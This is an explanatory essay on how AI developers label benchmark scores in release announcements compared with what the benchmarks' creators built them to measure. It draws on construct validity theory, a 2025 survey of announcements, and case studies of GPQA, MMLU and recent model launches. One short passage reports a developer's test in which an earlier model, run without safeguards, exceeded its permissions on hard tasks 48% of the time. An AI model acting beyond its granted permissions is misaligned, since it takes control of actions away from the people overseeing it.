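# How AI developers describe benchmarks in release announcements, and what those benchmarks were built to measure

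## What does a benchmark score say, and what does an announcement add to it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers and companies use to test and compare AI models. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, others of programming jobs or tasks on a simulated computer. When a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes an announcement, usually a blog post. There it reports the model's scores on a selection of benchmarks and links each to an ability, such as mathematics or software engineering. These descriptions often differ from what the benchmarks' creators said the scores would measure, and a reader who has only the announcement can rarely tell.

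*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had funded much early AI work on promises that did not come true, and it wanted a way to check for progress. It set concrete problems, gave everyone the same public data, and scored the entries on data that no entrant had seen. Machine-learning researchers now justify a new method mainly by showing that it beats the state of the art, the best result reported so far. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, their survey of 2025 announcements, that developers of large commercial models now make that claim mostly in press releases and company blogs.

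### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as its example. The benchmark's tasks are grade-school math word problems, each with a short answer. Its scoring rule is exact match, so the model gets the point only if its answer agrees with the key. The ability the score should measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

Scoring rules can change what counts as success. ImageNet, the picture-labelling benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, allowed a model five guesses per picture and counted it right if any of them matched the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and street furniture earns none.

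Testers run a model using a harness, which consists of software, prompts, tools and limits. They decide how to word the instructions, whether the model may search the web or execute code, and how many attempts it gets. Any of these choices can change the score. This is why *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a record that keeps the original question separate from the input the model received and stores the model's configuration with its answer.

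Some benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score of a particular group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. About a third of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with human performance.

A benchmark also has a stated purpose, which is what it measures and is for, according to the paper or page that introduced it. The test could run and produce a score without one. But *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a widely used definition, by Raji and colleagues, under which a dataset and a metric make a benchmark only together with an idea of the task or ability they represent. A later writer can replace that idea without changing any of the questions.

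### Benchmark paper, system card, announcement

Readers find benchmark scores in three kinds of document. The first is the benchmark paper, which is written for other researchers. It explains where the questions came from, who checked them, how scoring works, what the first models scored and, in the better papers, what the test leaves out. It is usually written before the model being announced exists, often by people with no connection to that model's developer.

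The developer writes both the system card and the announcement. A system card (or model card) is a long technical document on a model's tests and risks. Its likely readers are safety researchers, regulators and customers with compliance departments. The announcement is for everyone else, including people deciding whether to buy. Baack and colleagues left system cards out of their survey because they wanted to study how developers advertise capabilities to the general public, whereas the cards serve transparency, above all about safety. They also think companies probably run more benchmarks than they announce. The benchmark paper takes several pages to explain what a score means, but an announcement has room only for the score and a short phrase of explanation, called the ascribed competency.

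### What it takes to say that a test measures something

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should establish about a test before selling it, and found that the existing ideas did not cover personality tests. Two of its members then wrote the classic paper on the missing idea, construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that we assume people have and expect their test performance to reflect, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures.

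It becomes difficult to establish what a test measures when the tester wants to make claims about a quality that has no agreed measure. Some tests avoid this problem. An employer who finds that workers with high scores on a block-moving test do better on the factory floor can use the test without caring what it measures. A typing test for typists is a sample of the job itself.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. There is nothing to dispute if this is reported only as a correlation. But if someone announces that X measures proneness to anxiety, others could argue that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat over exams. Choosing between these interpretations takes more than one correlation. The anxiety interpretation would be stronger if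 X also correlated with an established anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of who is tense, and the ambition interpretation would be weaker if X were unrelated to career aims and social class. Whoever proposes an interpretation has the burden of proof.

The same test can therefore be a good measure of one thing and a bad measure of another, so validity has to be judged for each interpretation of its scores. The 1955 paper already makes this point, which later theorists built on: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick made it central to his theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which treats validity as a property of the meaning of the scores. He also named the two standard ways an interpretation can fail. The test can be too narrow for the construct, or its scores can reflect something irrelevant, as when poor readers who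 know their chemistry lose marks on a chemistry test full of long paragraphs.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned the idea into a procedure in which evaluators write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, including every assumption, and then look for evidence on the shakiest assumptions first. Some theorists disagree with this approach and hold that validity is a fact about the instrument, which is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two positions are compatible, because the critics define validity and Kane describes how to check for it. Kane's version is more useful for reading announcements, because the same benchmark score gets described in several ways and each description needs its own argument.

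### One score, four readings

Here is an invented case. A benchmark has 200 graduate-level chemistry questions, and a model answers 170 of them correctly, or 85%.

A raw count such as "170 of 200 correct" is the most modest claim a developer can make. To support it, the developer needs the questions, the answer key, the model's answers and a description of the harness. The count has no sampling error because it describes only those 200 questions. A second run might still give a slightly different count, since language models do not always give the same answer to the same question.

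Saying that a model "answers graduate chemistry questions" is a claim about more than the questions it was tested on. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. In NIST's summary, benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the fixed set, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the larger population of similar questions. A margin of error for the choice of questions makes sense only for generalized accuracy. For a score of 85% on 200 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 200, or 0.025, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points. If the 200 questions are a random draw from graduate chemistry, the model would probably get between 80% and 90% of the whole field right.

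Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for this step: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be a proper sample, and there must be enough of them. The 5 points deal only with the last condition. They would be the same if half the questions had been in the model's training data (contamination), or if the question writers had all been organic chemists. ImageNet's test set was large and its margins of error were narrow, yet when Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original method, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse. The order of the models hardly changed, so the original scores were still useful for anyone who only wants to know which model is better. For our chemistry model, the extra evidence would be its score on new questions by other writers, covering the whole syllabus and written after its training ended.

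"Reasons like a chemist" describes how a model reaches its answers, rather than the answers themselves. NIST's centre for AI testing explains construct validity with a similar case, in which people claim "mathematical reasoning" for a system when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering mathematics problems. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to claims of general reasoning that rest on graduate exam questions. Stanford HAI's policy brief on their work, *Validating Claims About AI*, adds that solving olympiad problems does not establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking. Even so, a given model may well reason at that level.

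Evidence against the rival explanations would help. It could come from testing whether the model still gets the answer when someone changes the numbers, swaps in an unfamiliar compound or removes the multiple-choice options, and from checking whether its mistakes resemble a chemist's. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people work through a test for this purpose, and mention a US Navy aptitude test that turned out, on inspection, to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

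The reading "can do a chemist's work" needs different evidence. Chemists plan syntheses, run instruments, notice when a result is too good, and are responsible for what happens in the fume cupboard. Supporting this reading would mean listing such tasks, testing the model on a fair sample of them under working conditions, and finding out the consequences of its errors. Another way would be to show that models with higher scores on the 200 questions also do better at laboratory work, as with the employer and the blocks. Neither method requires showing that the model reasons like a chemist, as the previous reading does. A model might do useful chemistry without reasoning that way, or reason well and still be useless in a laboratory. Each of the four readings is a stronger claim than the one before, but evidence for one is not partial evidence for the next.

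We often skip these steps with human candidates, and this rarely causes problems, because a student who can answer 170 such questions has usually also spent years in teaching laboratories. Nobody has shown that a model that can answer them also has the skills a student learns in the laboratory.

### Five ways to leave the design

An announcement can depart from a benchmark's design in several ways. The grouping below is provisional and does not come from any of the works above. It uses the chemistry test as the example throughout.

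1. The label changes. The authors called their test "closed-book chemistry questions", and the announcement files it under "scientific reasoning".
2. The purpose changes. The authors wanted to find out whether models know enough chemistry to be dangerous, and the developer offers the score as a reason for students to subscribe.
3. The claim widens to a larger skill or a whole job, as in the last two readings above.
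4. People enter the comparison. Twelve doctoral students answered the questions at three minutes each, without books, and averaged 70%. The announcement has the model "outperforming PhD chemists".
5. The test conditions change. The authors allowed one attempt and no tools. The developer let the model search the web, or had it answer each question many times and took the most frequent answer.

A single phrase can do several of these things at once. For example, "PhD-level chemist" relabels the test, implies that it covers more than it does, and adds a comparison with people.

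None of the five makes the score false. False or doctored scores are a separate problem, which Branford and Kraft raise about Meta's Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Errors in the benchmark are also a separate problem. If 10 of the 200 answer keys are wrong, the score is a worse measure of everything, including what the benchmark was built to measure, and even a careful announcement can't fix that. A benchmark's authors can also claim that it measures more than its tasks do. Baack and colleagues distinguish this from a developer departing from the benchmark's stated purpose, since a developer can repeat the authors' description faithfully and still mislead if the description itself claims too much.

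A mismatch between a benchmark's label and what it was built to measure doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. The person writing the announcement has to label a table for readers who have never heard of the benchmark, and "chemistry" is shorter than an accurate description. Branford and Kraft, severe critics of benchmarking, argue that much of the harm they describe comes from normal practices that each participant could defend.

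Departing from a test's original purpose can even be right. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first earned trust because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl remark that by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would sooner doubt the teachers than the score. Psychologists moved beyond the scale's original purpose only after other evidence had come in.

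## Which benchmarks do developers show, and what do they call them?

The fullest evidence comes from a survey by Baack and colleagues, which covered 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers. They recorded the 231 benchmarks that the developers presented publicly and compared what each developer said a benchmark measured with what its creators had claimed. The developers mostly showed different benchmarks, and when they showed the same one, they often disagreed about what it measured.

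### How the survey counted

The developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, plus four Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Baack and colleagues chose them by their results in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and by their place on a list of notable models in Stanford's AI Index. They read the main announcement for each release and ignored research papers and technical documentation. A benchmark counted as highlighted only if the developer named it and gave a score for it in a main table or figure. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the 139 releases.

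Developers often release one model in several sizes, and the team merged these into one release for its analysis. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 94 merged releases, so they are based on fairly small counts.

The developers' own labels were too inconsistent to use for counting. So the team read the paper or web page that introduced each benchmark, noted what the benchmark was claimed to measure, and sorted these claims into 22 categories under eight headings. Coding and mathematics, for example, both come under "specialized knowledge application". Using tools comes under "agentic task execution", where "agentic" means the model acts in several steps instead of just answering. A benchmark could go into more than one category.

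One author did all the sorting, and the others reviewed it and discussed the unclear cases. They acknowledge that several independent annotators would have been better. Team members also recalculated the statistics from the raw data, which would catch arithmetic errors but not doubtful categories. At least one category near the top of the list is doubtful. Baack and colleagues count GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a mathematics benchmark, although by their own breakdown the questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. The label has some basis, since many physics questions need mathematics, but if a developer had used it, the team might well have recorded a mismatch.

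To rank the benchmarks, they calculated a popularity score:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

Some developers release many more models than others, so ranking benchmarks by release count alone would mostly reflect the choices of the busiest ones. Each benchmark's score is therefore √(developers × releases). A benchmark that 10 developers show in a total of 40 releases scores √(10 × 40), or 20. It ranks above one that 3 developers show in a total of 60 releases, which scores √(3 × 60), or about 13.4.

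The table gives the ranks of some of the leading benchmarks. People can use a closed model only through a company's service, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

| Benchmark | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics competition) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
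| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Developers highlighted AIME 2025 most often overall, although it doesn't come first in any of these groups. Baack and colleagues give this overall ranking in their results, but in their discussion they put GPQA Diamond first. The discussion is probably mistaken, because GPQA Diamond leads only among Western developers and closed models.

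The benchmarks that developers report differ widely by region. American companies releasing closed models often report different tests from Chinese companies releasing open-weight ones.

### What the developers chose

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The numbers fall quickly down the ranking. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most highlighted benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Baack and colleagues conclude that the announcements offer very little basis for comparing models.

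The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem. The list has separate entries for GPQA Diamond, GPQA Main and GPQA Science, which all come from the same paper, and for HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. It also includes some very specialized tests, such as GTZAN, which tests music genre recognition, and ImgEdit, which tests image editing. Developers whose models only handle text have no use for either. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these rarely reported tests, because even AIME 2025 was missing from more than half of the announcements.

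Known faults in a benchmark don't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published studies contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the survey came after that report. The timing weakens this evidence, since the benchmark was only six months old when the report came out and was still spreading.

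Developers also created, wholly or partly, 36 of the benchmarks and then reported their own models' scores on them. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created. This is a concern because a developer decides what goes into its own test and can drop the test if the results are disappointing.

Baack and colleagues think the practice is growing, because 52.8% of the 36 date from 2025. They see a similar shift among all benchmark authors. Across the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% of authors work in industry and 39.0% in universities, but for benchmarks published in 2025 the figures are 49.3% and 33.0%. They may be right, but one year's announcements aren't enough evidence. A company can highlight its own benchmark on the day it publishes it, whereas a university group has to wait for companies to notice its work. Industry would therefore be overrepresented among the newest benchmarks in any year's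 announcements, even if its share of benchmark development weren't growing.

The survey also misdates SWE-bench Verified, which it lists as by far the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025. OpenAI published it in August 2024, so Humanity's Last Exam, which came second, should be first.

SWE-bench Verified is also a good reason not to dismiss every test that a developer makes. OpenAI made it by having programmers check the tasks in an existing academic benchmark, and OpenAI's competitors adopted it. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) still counted SWE-bench among the benchmarks that "the labs love to list in their model releases".

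A developer's own test can make its model look less impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI recognized that earlier exposure to these vulnerabilities might have affected the result, so it built its own version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model scored 39% on that version, according to a blog post about the launch by the company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop, because the newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit.

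The figure of 36 doesn't cover looser connections. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it reported results on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. Rojas (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the benchmark comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. OpenAI also reported a result on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments that carries the name of Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. The GPT-6 Astra announcement includes testimonials about Devin and from Harvey. Such companies have good reason to want accurate tests, since they have to choose a model themselves, but they also sell products that run on the model they choose.

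The survey found no safety benchmarks. Baack and colleagues use "safety" to cover matters such as how a model portrays race and gender, or whether it can resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack it). They did not look at system cards, where developers put most of their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has long sections on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

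The announcements have changed a little since then. The one for GPT-6 Astra includes a test OpenAI built to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI offers this as one piece of evidence that Astra is its "most aligned model", a much broader claim than a single test can support.

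### Reasons to leave a benchmark out

Omitting a benchmark from an announcement can look suspicious. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan gives an example from 2024. Anthropic announced Claude 3 with scores on ten standard benchmarks. Two months later, OpenAI announced GPT-4o with scores on only six of them, and this selection also differed from the one it had used for GPT-4. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but has no evidence of this.

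A developer can make its model look better than an equally good rival by choosing which benchmarks to show. Suppose each model has an even chance of coming out ahead on any benchmark, the results are independent, and one developer wants a table of six benchmarks with its own model ahead on all of them. If it has to name the six in advance, its chance is 1 in 64. If it can run ten benchmarks and then choose, it needs to win at least six of them, and the chance is about 38%. With twenty, the chance is about 98%. Real results are not independent, because a model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on the next, so choosing helps less than this in practice. But developers have far more than twenty benchmarks available.

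In June 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Fable 5 was state of the art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". The claim may be entirely true, but how much it means depends on which benchmarks Anthropic tested.

A missing result can also have many innocent explanations. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, marked many table cells "not reported". They explain that the developer may never have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have left it out for strategic reasons, and that some tests don't apply to some models. They don't try to separate these cases because the public record doesn't allow it.

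One of their findings suggests that leaving a benchmark out can be more honest than including it. They found no published scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or on the mathematics test MATH-500 for any of the four frontier models they examined, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. This is probably because both benchmarks are saturated, meaning the leading models score so high that the results no longer separate them. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, has published scores of 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, which look like a frontier model's results. On GPQA Diamond, which developers of all kinds still report, it scored 78.7%, against 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sarvam did nothing wrong by publishing its results, but a reader who saw only the MMLU and MATH-500 scores could easily overrate the model.

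The same thing is now happening to GPQA Diamond. In figures from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, reproduced by the software vendor CodingFleet, the model scores 94.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94.3%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap is less than half a question. On FrontierCode Diamond, a coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the nearest model from another company, scored 5.7%. A developer with room for only one of these results would be sensible to choose FrontierCode because it separates the models more clearly, but that choice also makes its own model look better, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided it.

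Cost is another reason developers leave out benchmarks. A multiple-choice question takes a model seconds or minutes. In OSWorld 2.0, the model operates a desktop computer, and OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. At 40 minutes each, a hundred tasks would take almost 67 hours of running time, and repeating tasks or testing a competitor's model would add to that. A small developer may not be able to afford it. A developer might also drop a benchmark because it has found the questions in its training data, which is to its credit.

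### What they called LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems. Its authors keep adding new ones so that testers can use only problems that appeared after a model's training. They describe it as "a holistic and contamination-free benchmark for evaluating code capabilities". According to Baack and colleagues, only 53.7% of the announcements that showed it (probably 22 of 41) presented it as a coding benchmark.

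DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai put the benchmark under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also linked it to agents' abilities. xAI called it "Coding" in one release and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. Alibaba variously presented it as a test of following instructions, as "post-training" and as "text".

"Reasoning" is one of the better labels, because the hard part of a contest problem is often working out a method, which a competent programmer can then quickly turn into code. As with the chemistry test in the previous section, though, the developer needs some evidence that the model isn't recalling a solution it has seen. The dates of LiveCodeBench's problems can provide some of that evidence if the developer used only recent ones.

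The link with agents is much harder to defend. The model receives a clearly stated problem and writes a program, or perhaps repairs one. It doesn't have to navigate a computer, choose between tools or carry out a long plan. A developer could give the model tools, but that would change the test, and the developer should say so beside the score.

The headings "Text", "post-training" and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" don't name abilities that LiveCodeBench could measure. "Text" is the kind of material the model handles, and "post-training" is a late stage of training in which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. "Cost-efficient Intelligence" sounds like the heading of a chart that compares scores with prices. These headings are uninformative, but unlike the agent label, they don't give readers a false idea of the tasks. So not all of the other 46.3% of announcements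 misdescribe LiveCodeBench. Some contradict the LiveCodeBench paper on what the benchmark measures, and others just have a vague heading above the table.

A second label seems fair if it names something the tasks require and the reader can still find out what the tasks were. "Reasoning, on programming contest problems" would meet both conditions. It also helps if the developer keeps the same label across releases. When xAI moved LiveCodeBench from one heading to another, the tasks did not change, but someone following xAI's progress in coding would have lost one of the scores they were tracking.

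### The announcements of late 2026

OpenAI has since done something similar with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents. The GPT-6 Astra announcement lists the model's score under the heading "The world's best computer use model", next to two other computer-use tests. In November, the company used the benchmark for a different claim. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), a summary of the GPT-6.2 announcement, introduces the benchmark as a test of "multistep professional work", on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

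Both labels may be fair, since most professional work now happens on a computer, but they suggest different explanations for the 5.2 points. The September heading would lead a reader to assume that the new model had become better at navigating windows and menus, while the November heading would suggest that it had become better at the work itself. The total score doesn't show which is right, because a model fails the task whether it gets stuck in a menu or misunderstands the accounts.

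The change of label fits the way OpenAI presented the two models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the slogan "A new standard for professional work", and OpenAI promises in one section that the models' professional outputs match industry standards. Anthropic also organizes its claims largely by field. The sections of *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) include coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering, and a short description of the page adds finance. Baack and colleagues had already noticed during 2025 that developers were highlighting more tests of agents and fewer of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

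Anthropic's announcement lists the model's achievements in pre-release testing before any benchmarks. The model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These achievements avoid some of the difficulties with benchmarks, because readers don't have to ask what ability a solved problem represents. But they are even more selective than benchmarks, since readers don't learn how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic posted a separate table of fourteen benchmarks on X, half a minute after announcing the model's speed and price.

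OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on several benchmarks with the same names this year, but they often use different versions. The table shows three examples. The Claude Fable 5 scores come from CodingFleet, which took them from Anthropic. The Terminal-Bench score for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Next Web (2026), and the other OpenAI results come from OpenAI and Newsroom America.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, September and November 2026 |
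| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | Version 2.1: Claude Fable 5, 88.0% | Version 4.0: GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% |
| OSWorld | Open-ended tasks on a desktop computer | OSWorld-Verified: Claude Fable 5, 85.0% | OSWorld 2.0: GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
| FrontierCode | Programming | Diamond: Claude Fable 5, 29.3% | Version 2.0: GPT-6.2 Sol within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra |

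Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench must be much harder than version 2.1, because GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on version 2.1 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 37.3% on version 4.0. A reader who remembered only the benchmark's name could therefore be misled into thinking that GPT-6 Astra was far behind an older Anthropic model at command-line work. OpenAI's label for OSWorld, "computer use", is accurate at least, since the benchmark was built to test agents on open-ended tasks in real computer environments.

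The two companies' latest models can be compared directly on Agents' Last Exam, where OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. A similar note appeared in September about BenchCAD, in which models reconstruct computer-aided designs from pictures. Vellum, another software vendor, mentions that the Claude models had run under modified settings. Such notes are easy to miss, but they affect whether the comparison is fair.

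In these announcements, the label and the test differ most for science. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI believes GPT-6.2 Astra is "the best model in the world for scientists", and the first evidence OpenAI gives is a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Like the claim about a chemist's work in the previous section, this one covers a whole job, and a lead on one benchmark can't establish it. OpenAI then cites a record on the Vals Science Index, this time with a description of the tasks. Models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. A biologist can at least use that description to judge how closely the test resembles their own work.

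## How did exam scores come to stand for expert-level intelligence?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), claims in its first sentence that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on a set of physics, biology and chemistry problems. The problems come from GPQA, a benchmark that researchers wrote to study how people might supervise AI.

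### A test for studying supervision

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. They were interested in scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. One way to study it is to give someone a question they can't answer alone and an AI assistant that may be wrong, and see whether they reach the right answer together. This requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the person can't look up. Rein and colleagues therefore wanted questions that were "hard and Google-proof", a phrase Baack and colleagues quote.

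The people hired to write and check the questions had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for them. One expert wrote a question with four possible answers. A second expert in the same field tried it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields attempted it. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants. They had more than half an hour, according to Steel.dev, a software company that keeps a register of benchmarks.

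According to LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, the experts got 65% of the questions right, or 74% leaving out mistakes they clearly recognized afterwards. The non-experts got 34%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. If someone knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses the rest, their expected score is p + 0.25(1 − p). Under this model, the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and the experts knew 53%.

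Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Rein and colleagues chose questions on which both expert checkers agreed with the question's writer and most of the non-experts were wrong. The experts' accuracy on Diamond is 81.3%, so an expert who answered incorrectly but then accepted the writer's explanation must have counted as agreeing.

*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of current scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond. That figure is for the full GPQA collection. Experts scored 81.3% on Diamond, so the page understates their accuracy by about 16 points. But 81.3% overstates the experts' ability, since the GPQA team selected the questions partly because experts had agreed on the answers.

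### From "PhD-level accuracy" to "expert-level intelligence"

OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions instead of using either figure. They scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, a news article that the website Human Progress reposted. Using new experts was sensible, since they had played no part in selecting the questions. But the announcement omits how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could look anything up.

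OpenAI also cautioned that the result did not mean that o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it was better at some problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve. That is a fair account of the evidence. But in the same paragraph, OpenAI calls GPQA Diamond "a difficult intelligence benchmark", although it was not designed to measure intelligence.

The announcement's appendix breaks the scores down by subject. These scores come from one attempt at each question, which puts o1's total slightly below 78%. GPT-4o was OpenAI's previous main model.

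| Subject | Share of GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 47% | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Physics | 43% | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Biology | 10% | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| All | 100% | 50.6% | 77.3% |

o1's lead over the experts comes from physics. In chemistry and biology, it scored below the experts' overall average. OpenAI did not publish the experts' results by subject, so it is unclear whether o1 beat the chemists. The biology score is based on about twenty questions, so each answer changes it by about five points. The claim that o1 exceeds PhD-level accuracy is therefore true of its total score, but OpenAI's figures don't establish it for chemistry or biology.

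The table also bears on a dispute about what GPQA measures. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a blog post, argues that the questions test a model's ability to retrieve information that search engines can't easily find. Baack and colleagues similarly object that a question can be hard to look up because the information is scarce, even if it doesn't need much reasoning. But o1, which OpenAI trained to reason for longer, outscored GPT-4o by 33.3 points in physics, 24.5 in chemistry and 7.6 in biology. These differences would make sense if the physics questions need many steps and the biology questions mostly need a fact. They aren't conclusive, because o1 may also have known more than GPT-4o.

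OpenAI's language had become broader by August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5 as a model that puts "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert. The announcement included results on many tests, among them a GPQA score of 88.4% for the Pro version without tools. OpenAI's 2024 claim was about accuracy on a named benchmark, so others could check it, but it's hard to think of a score that would confirm or refute the 2025 slogan.

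Baack and colleagues have a different worry about GPQA. Because it was built to study oversight, they think a high score suggests that a model has outpaced human oversight, which supports a story about superhuman AI. But an expert wrote the answer to every question and other experts checked it, so experts might still be able to supervise a model that got them all right.

### The experts who never took MMLU

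Google had made a similar claim nine months before o1, with weaker evidence. In December 2023 it announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to "outperform human experts" on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. MMLU has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, nutrition and religion. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues created it in 2020 to measure how well a language model could recall and apply knowledge from its training text.

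Google compared Gemini Ultra with an expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated without testing a group of experts. Where questions came from a real exam, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such data, they made what they called an educated guess. The people who took MMLU were crowd workers with no special training, and they scored 34.5%.

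The 89.8% expert estimate describes a hypothetical panel in which a top medical candidate answers the medical questions and a top law candidate answers the legal ones. It is good enough for a rough comparison, but not for judging a difference of 0.2 points. Google also generated 32 worked answers to each question and, in most cases, used the most common one. With the usual method of one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below both the expert estimate and GPT-4's 86.4%.

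The word "expert" had an even looser meaning for MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. OpenAI announced that o1 scored 78.2% on the test, making it the first model to be "competitive with human experts." The human experts in MMMU's published baseline were college seniors who could consult their textbooks, and their scores ranged from about 76% to 89%.

### A contest for school students

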